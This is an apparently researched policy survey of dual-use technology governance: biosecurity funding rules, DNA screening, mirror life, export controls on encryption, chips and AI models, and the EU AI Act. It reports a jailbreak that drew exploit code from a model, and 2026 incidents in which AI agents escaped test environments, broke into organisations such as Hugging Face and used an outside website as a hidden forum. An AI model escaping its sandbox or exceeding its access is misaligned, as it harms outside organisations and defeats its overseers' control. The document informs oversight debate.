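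The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. In 2012, the same seven outcomes led only to a review, and only for research on listed pathogens. The ban covers research on any biological agent.

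A single government-wide body must review any project that might produce one of these outcomes before an agency funds it. The body may recommend funding only if it concludes that the project doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they say it doesn't. An institution can lose its current funding over a violation and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new organisms on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern.

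Reactions have been mixed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of tighter regulation, as saying that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. According to Huxiu, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

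The vagueness is hard to avoid. A list of pathogens is clear but soon out of date, and it can't include an organism that doesn't exist yet. A definition based on outcomes covers new organisms, but researchers often do an experiment because they don't know what will happen. The policy's test is whether relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts will disagree about that. Because universities could lose five years of funding, they will probably turn down some harmless projects. The new review body could reduce this problem by publishing its reasoning, but the policy requires only an annual report on its recommendations.

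### Private money and DNA made to order

All these rules depend on federal money. A university that takes federal life-science funds must report dangerous research that somebody else pays for, but the 2026 policy doesn't ban that research. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report it. The policy only "strongly encourages" such companies to follow similar procedures, and warns that they may lose the chance of future federal funding if they don't. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

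Anyone in the United States who keeps certain listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government and pass security checks, even if their work is privately funded. But these rules focus more on who holds a dangerous organism than on what a scientist might make from a safer one. Funding conditions were a quick way to regulate in 1976, when the government paid for most of the work, but they become less useful as more of the money comes from private sources.

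Companies that make DNA offer another place to apply control. Many laboratories order long pieces of DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier instead of building them themselves. These suppliers are a chokepoint, meaning a group small enough to make control practical. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a legitimate reason to want it. Staff look into any matches, since many are harmless. A group of large suppliers agreed to do this in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

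A voluntary system is weak because a supplier can save money by not screening, and anyone with bad intentions will look for that supplier. In 2024 the Biden administration again used funding conditions, with a framework under which researchers with federal grants would buy only from companies that screen. The order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework. A rule for grant holders gives suppliers a reason to screen, but it doesn't stop a company from selling unscreened DNA to everyone else. Preventing those sales would take a law that binds suppliers, and customers could still order from a country without one. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site.

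Screening also has a technical limit, because it works best on sequences that resemble known threats. In 2025 researchers led by a Microsoft team reported that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned, and that updates then caught most of them. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues more generally that progress in making DNA is undermining oversight based on particular sequences and organisms. She wants regulators to look at a system's properties, intended use and setting. This is sensible for reviewing a research project, but a supplier with thousands of orders a day needs a quick test, so it will probably keep relying mainly on sequences and customer checks.

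### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each, with right-handed DNA and proteins built from left-handed parts. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. Mirror life would be a whole organism, such as a bacterium, made of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away.

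In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium. Predators of ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either, and many antibiotics might not work. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells. The group asked researchers not to make mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for the work, unless convincing evidence emerged that it would be safe.

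Institutions have responded quickly by the standards of this field. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", according to the Carnegie Endowment's announcement of an international working group on preventing it. The journalist Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to make mirror organisms now, although the EU, the United States and China funded related projects as recently as 2019. The US policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research, so it can't receive federal funding. But Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against it.

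Several proposals would go further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, as a step towards government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. They would start work on legislation and treaties immediately because both take a long time.

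Mirror life is probably the easiest case for acting early. Nobody sells mirror organisms, few scientists still want to make them, and most of the expected benefits come from nonliving mirror molecules. Many of the scientists involved are asking for their own line of work to end, whereas those in 1975 were deciding how to resume work they wanted to do.

Scientists easily agreed not to build a mirror organism, but they still disagree about which earlier steps to give up. Work on mirror molecules and attempts to build ordinary cells from scratch are both valuable, and together they could make a mirror cell much easier to create. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* argues for stopping well short of a mirror cell, even if this means losing some useful research. The contributor reasons that malicious people couldn't create mirror organisms unless legitimate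 scientists did most of the work first. That is plausible today, but the estimate of 10 to 30 years is uncertain, and a wide ban would hurt researchers who already have projects and funding.

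## Export controls, from encryption to AI models

Export controls govern what leaves a country, whereas most rules for risky biology govern what scientists may do within it. In the United States, export controls also cover some knowledge that never leaves the country. In June 2026, the US government used them to force two AI models offline.

### Licences, lists and foreign colleagues

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a control list that describes items by their technical properties, such as the speed of a chip or the accuracy of a machine tool. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Most ordinary goods are not on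 the list and need a licence only in special cases, such as when the buyer is on a government blacklist.

An applicant must tell BIS who will receive the item and how they will use it. The buyer may be lying or may resell it, so US officers sometimes visit to check whether the item is where it should be. There are few such officers, and they need the host government's cooperation.

US law also treats some disclosures within the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an engineer from India, this counts as an export to India even if the engineer never leaves Texas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes this "deemed export" rule, which covers the release of technology or source code (a program as a programmer writes it). Releases to US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The rule makes some sense because engineers can take what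 they know home, but it burdens laboratories that employ many foreigners.

Changing the control list takes time. BIS can act faster by privately telling a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's export controls achieve little if buyers can get the same item from another country. The Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated national control lists since 1996 and now has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. It replaced a Cold War committee in which Western allies could block one another's sales to the Soviet bloc, a veto that Wassenaar members don't have. Members agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use items, and each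 member writes the lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. Members tell one another about some of the sales they refuse. The arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors, so nobody checks how strictly a member applies the lists.

Russia can block changes to the Wassenaar control lists, so in 2024 the United States and several allies began to adopt matching national controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment.

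Controls agreed by consensus can still be badly defined. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added controls aimed at "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. The controls were meant for companies that sell spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers use similar techniques to test networks. A 2015 US draft rule might have required an American to get a licence before explaining a flaw to a foreign software company. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, recounts how opposition from researchers and industry forced the Commerce Department to withdraw the draft. Wassenaar's members narrowed the controls in 2017.

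### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the United States listed encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want strong encryption to spread. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to limit the versions they sold abroad to weaker 40-bit keys.

A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. At that speed, trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10^23 years.

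The controls were hard to maintain because the mathematics was already public. Academics had published the main ideas in the 1970s, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The controls also didn't apply to books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code. MIT Press used this exemption to publish PGP's source code as a book while Zimmermann was still under investigation.

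The courts were also becoming a problem for the government. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a licence, arguing that source code is speech. A district court agreed, and so did a panel of appeal judges in May 1999, but the appeal court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* concludes from the debates of this period that governments can control intangible code. This is true in general, but the Supreme Court never decided how far the US constitution protects someone who wants to publish it.

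Foreign companies sold encryption that American companies couldn't export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments, and American software companies complained that they were losing customers. The government's 1993 compromise, the Clipper Chip, encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys, and hardly anyone outside government wanted it.

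In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. In January 2000 the department let companies export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a technical review. Anyone could put source code online as long as they notified the government.

The encryption controls worked for several years on ordinary people, who used whatever encryption came with their browser. They worked much less well on criminals and foreign spies, who had more reason to look for better encryption. People often cite this history to show that controlling code is futile, which overlooks the controls' effect on ordinary users. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weakened keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

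### Chips and model weights

Advanced chips are easier to control than code because they are physical and few companies can make them. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia responded by designing a chip for Chinese customers that fell just below the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. The rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China.

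The Foreign Policy in Focus essay argues that these controls have slowed China because chips are heavy and hard to smuggle in bulk, whereas a trained model is a file. The contrast is fair, but chips are still smuggled on a large scale. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. A bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House in January 2026 but had not become law by June.

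In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government lost its only listed control on weights.

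The US has since tightened and then loosened its controls on chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, but by July the government was promising to grant the licences. In January 2026 BIS started considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

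William Reinsch, who ran US dual-use export controls in the late 1990s, thinks there may be no right answer to how strict export controls should be. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that loose controls let American technology reach China and Russia, while strict ones cost American companies the income they need for research and encourage buyers to find other suppliers. He lists encryption and semiconductors among the technologies where this has happened.

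### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic, a US developer of frontier models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems. On June 12, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

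The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

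The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code.

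*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a much more alarming account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Outsiders cannot easily judge between these accounts. Anthropic wanted its product back, but it did name the models it had compared. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision followed a government evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). The letter to Anthropic contained no technical details.

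### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk could justify keeping the models from a Russian agency, but not obviously from every foreigner.

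Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

| Target | Whom a control would affect | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them; ordinary users never receive them | The clearest fit with export law |
| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Users who get past the safeguards | Arguable, if the answer is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
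| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because export law has not usually covered remote use of software |

The June letter seems to have aimed at the widest of these targets. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points to three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House also passed its remote access bill because members thought BIS needed new powers, and the bill is largely unnecessary if BIS already has them.

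The best argument for the government may be that foreign users could copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, using only its answers. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't count giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export. This is a good reading of the current rules, but it does less to address the security concern.

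Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Lutnick had followed the statute's requirements for public notice and consultation with other departments. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, so BIS consulted less widely before restricting these models worldwide than it would for a routine licence. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

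On June 26, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. It at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations.

Anthropic had made several changes and promises by then:

- It trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.
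- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, in line with a voluntary scheme that President Trump had set up by executive order that month.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

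GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and if Anthropic's tests were accurate, the new filter removed little that an attacker couldn't get from another model. The early access is probably more important than the filter. But other developers can't learn much from the episode about what would lead to such an order or end one, because the government published no criteria.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asks for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step that needs no new statute. BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so every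 developer would know them in advance.

Kessler was not keen on more rules. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. Knowing this may persuade them to cooperate, but it also makes the scheme less voluntary.

### Weights that anyone can download

The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic could cut off access to its models. If the company had published the weights on June 9, three days before the letter arrived, it could not have cut off access to them.

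US export regulations exclude most software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions, and the AI Diffusion Rule made a similar exception for models with published weights. The US government also can't easily stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. For example, the company behind Kimi K2.7 releases the weights of its models from China, so an order to Anthropic couldn't affect anyone who had already downloaded one of those models.

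Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The government could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. This would revive Bernstein's argument that requiring a licence to publish is unconstitutional. The government could answer that weights are more like a machine than an essay, since people can read source code but can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. It is hard to predict which side would win.

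Training chips are another chokepoint. Controls on chips can slow a foreign developer before it has a model, and some people also want to use the chips to verify compliance with a future AI treaty. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, and would concentrate on regulating its use at home.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Encryption became a dual-use problem again in December 2026, this time because AI had found ways to weaken it. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding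 their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

They said there was no immediate threat to the public. A newer set of US standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

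The public warning was confusing. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The same day it joined two other US agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*).

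Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw is widely expected to tell the software's maker, give it time to issue a fix (often 90 days), and then publish the flaw. This doesn't work well for a mathematical weakness in an algorithm, because no single company can fix it. Millions of products may use the same algorithm, and replacing it everywhere can take years.

In July 2026 Anthropic had published two other attacks that its AI had found, saying that they affected no system in use (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). That is a sensible criterion, but the company chose it on its own. In December two companies and one government decided what everyone else would learn. The government is not neutral in such cases, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A bank in Brazil, for example, may depend on the same algorithms but has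 no say in these decisions.

In 1974 IBM researchers made a similar discovery, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics rediscovered the method and published it about sixteen years later. The new secret may not last as long, since two companies have already found weaknesses independently, and they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding the methods gives defenders some time, but it also leaves most of them to replace their systems without being able to check how urgent the work is. The companies gave no date for publishing the details.

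## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models themselves. The duties in that chapter have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The EU therefore already had a statute for such models when the US government forced two of them offline in June 2026 without publishing any criteria for doing so.

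The Act lets a company release a model without a licence or the Commission's approval, but the company must meet certain duties, and the Commission can intervene if the company doesn't. The rules apply to "providers", companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, wherever they are based.

### Which models pose "systemic risk"

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The European Commission describes these risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

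*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A developer can estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

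Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

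This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order. A model trained on the same data would cross the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold.

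### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

Training methods keep improving. If the computation needed falls tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite, another developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 10^25 operations about thirteen months later and avoid the presumption. Distillation lets a smaller model acquire abilities that took far more computation to create. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

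The threshold also covers models that are not very dangerous. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross it with models well behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models but also more of the ordinary ones, and raising it would cover fewer of both.

The Act allows for some of this. Article 51 tells the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, lists what it may consider, including:

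- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of business and other users;
- the kinds of input and output;
- the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

These criteria are closer than the compute threshold to what makes a model dangerous, but they have no effect until somebody investigates. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold, by contrast, must itself notify the Commission.

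### Four duties and a code

artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 55* sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
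- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act's wording leaves open many details of what providers must do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the duties into procedures. The code is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

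A company that follows the code's safety chapter does roughly this:

1. It writes a framework that sets out how it will measure risks and which levels it will accept.
2. It assesses at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model against its own criteria and goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.
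4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that this must cover how the company uses the model in its own AI development, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.
5. It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

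The company must also decide who is responsible for all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people who do these jobs need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

### What the Commission can do

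Under its new powers, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask the provider to correct a problem (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). It can also take the more severe step of restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market (compliancehub.wiki). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

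Withdrawal works well against a model that a company runs on its own servers and sells to Europeans. It does little about published weights that people have already downloaded, or about a model that the company uses only internally. Even in these cases, the Commission has some leverage, because the company probably wants to keep selling its other models in the EU.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left their developers' test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems.

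The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. The company had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

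OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The public learned of this only in September, from independent security researchers who alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

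OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

The Act leaves room for that. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that injures nobody fits this list awkwardly. The code of practice is clearer, because it also includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident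 Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. (Arnold and Llerena doubt that similar US state laws required a report even on Hugging Face.)

Businesses have criticised the vague terms in the definition. Broad terms can cover harms that legislators didn't foresee, such as agents escaping from tests, which few legislators were thinking about in 2024. But a company that has to decide what "serious" means has a reason to define it narrowly. The Commission has issued a reporting template and, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could remove much of the remaining doubt by stating that any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems counts as a serious incident.

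### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission first used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to selected developers, without naming them. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

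On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also says the Act should not apply to product testing before a model goes on the market or into service. All the Anthropic incidents and the Hugging Face breach happened during tests, so several lawyers doubt the Act covers them.

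Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to models that a company keeps for itself. The law firm Weil advises that it generally doesn't if the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the view that this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It relies on a recital, and recitals guide courts but don't bind them.

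Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to reconcile the provisions. On this reading, the Act exempts tests done before a company starts using a model internally but applies once that use begins, unless scientific research is the model's only purpose. This distinction is sensible, but one of the main provisions behind it concerns a provider's "own use in the Union", which may not cover a model that runs only in a Californian office.

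The Commission's position is stronger for models that a company sells in Europe. In its view, a provider's duties begin with the main training run and last for the rest of the model's life, including testing. Those duties could cover GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was offering it in the EU. This interpretation is less helpful for the unreleased model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an internal-only model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

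The exemption makes sense if the risks of research stay in the laboratory. Here outsiders suffered harm before release, so a rule that begins at release would have come too late for them. That is a good reason to change the Act if the courts accept the companies' interpretation, but it doesn't settle what the present text means. The dates could cause another dispute, because the known incidents began when the duties already applied but before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

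### Objections to the Act

Some businesses find the Act too burdensome. The European Commission acknowledged that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in applying it, and in July 2026 legislators passed a simplifying amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses but also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. The 10^25 threshold stayed the same. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can afford to test it. The burden matters more for smaller developers that cross the threshold as chips get cheaper, which is a reason for the Commission to review the threshold regularly.

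The AI Office may be too small for its job. Before its powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The OPCW has more than three times as many employees, but it covers thousands of sites, while only a few companies make frontier models. The AI Office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission convened on October 9 for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. But most of these experts have other jobs, so they can't replace permanent staff who know a company's systems well.

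The objection that companies assess themselves is harder to answer. IAEA inspectors also start from a state's own declaration, but the agency decides how much missing plutonium matters. Under the code of practice, each company largely sets its own level of acceptable risk. Martino Lena argues that companies also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

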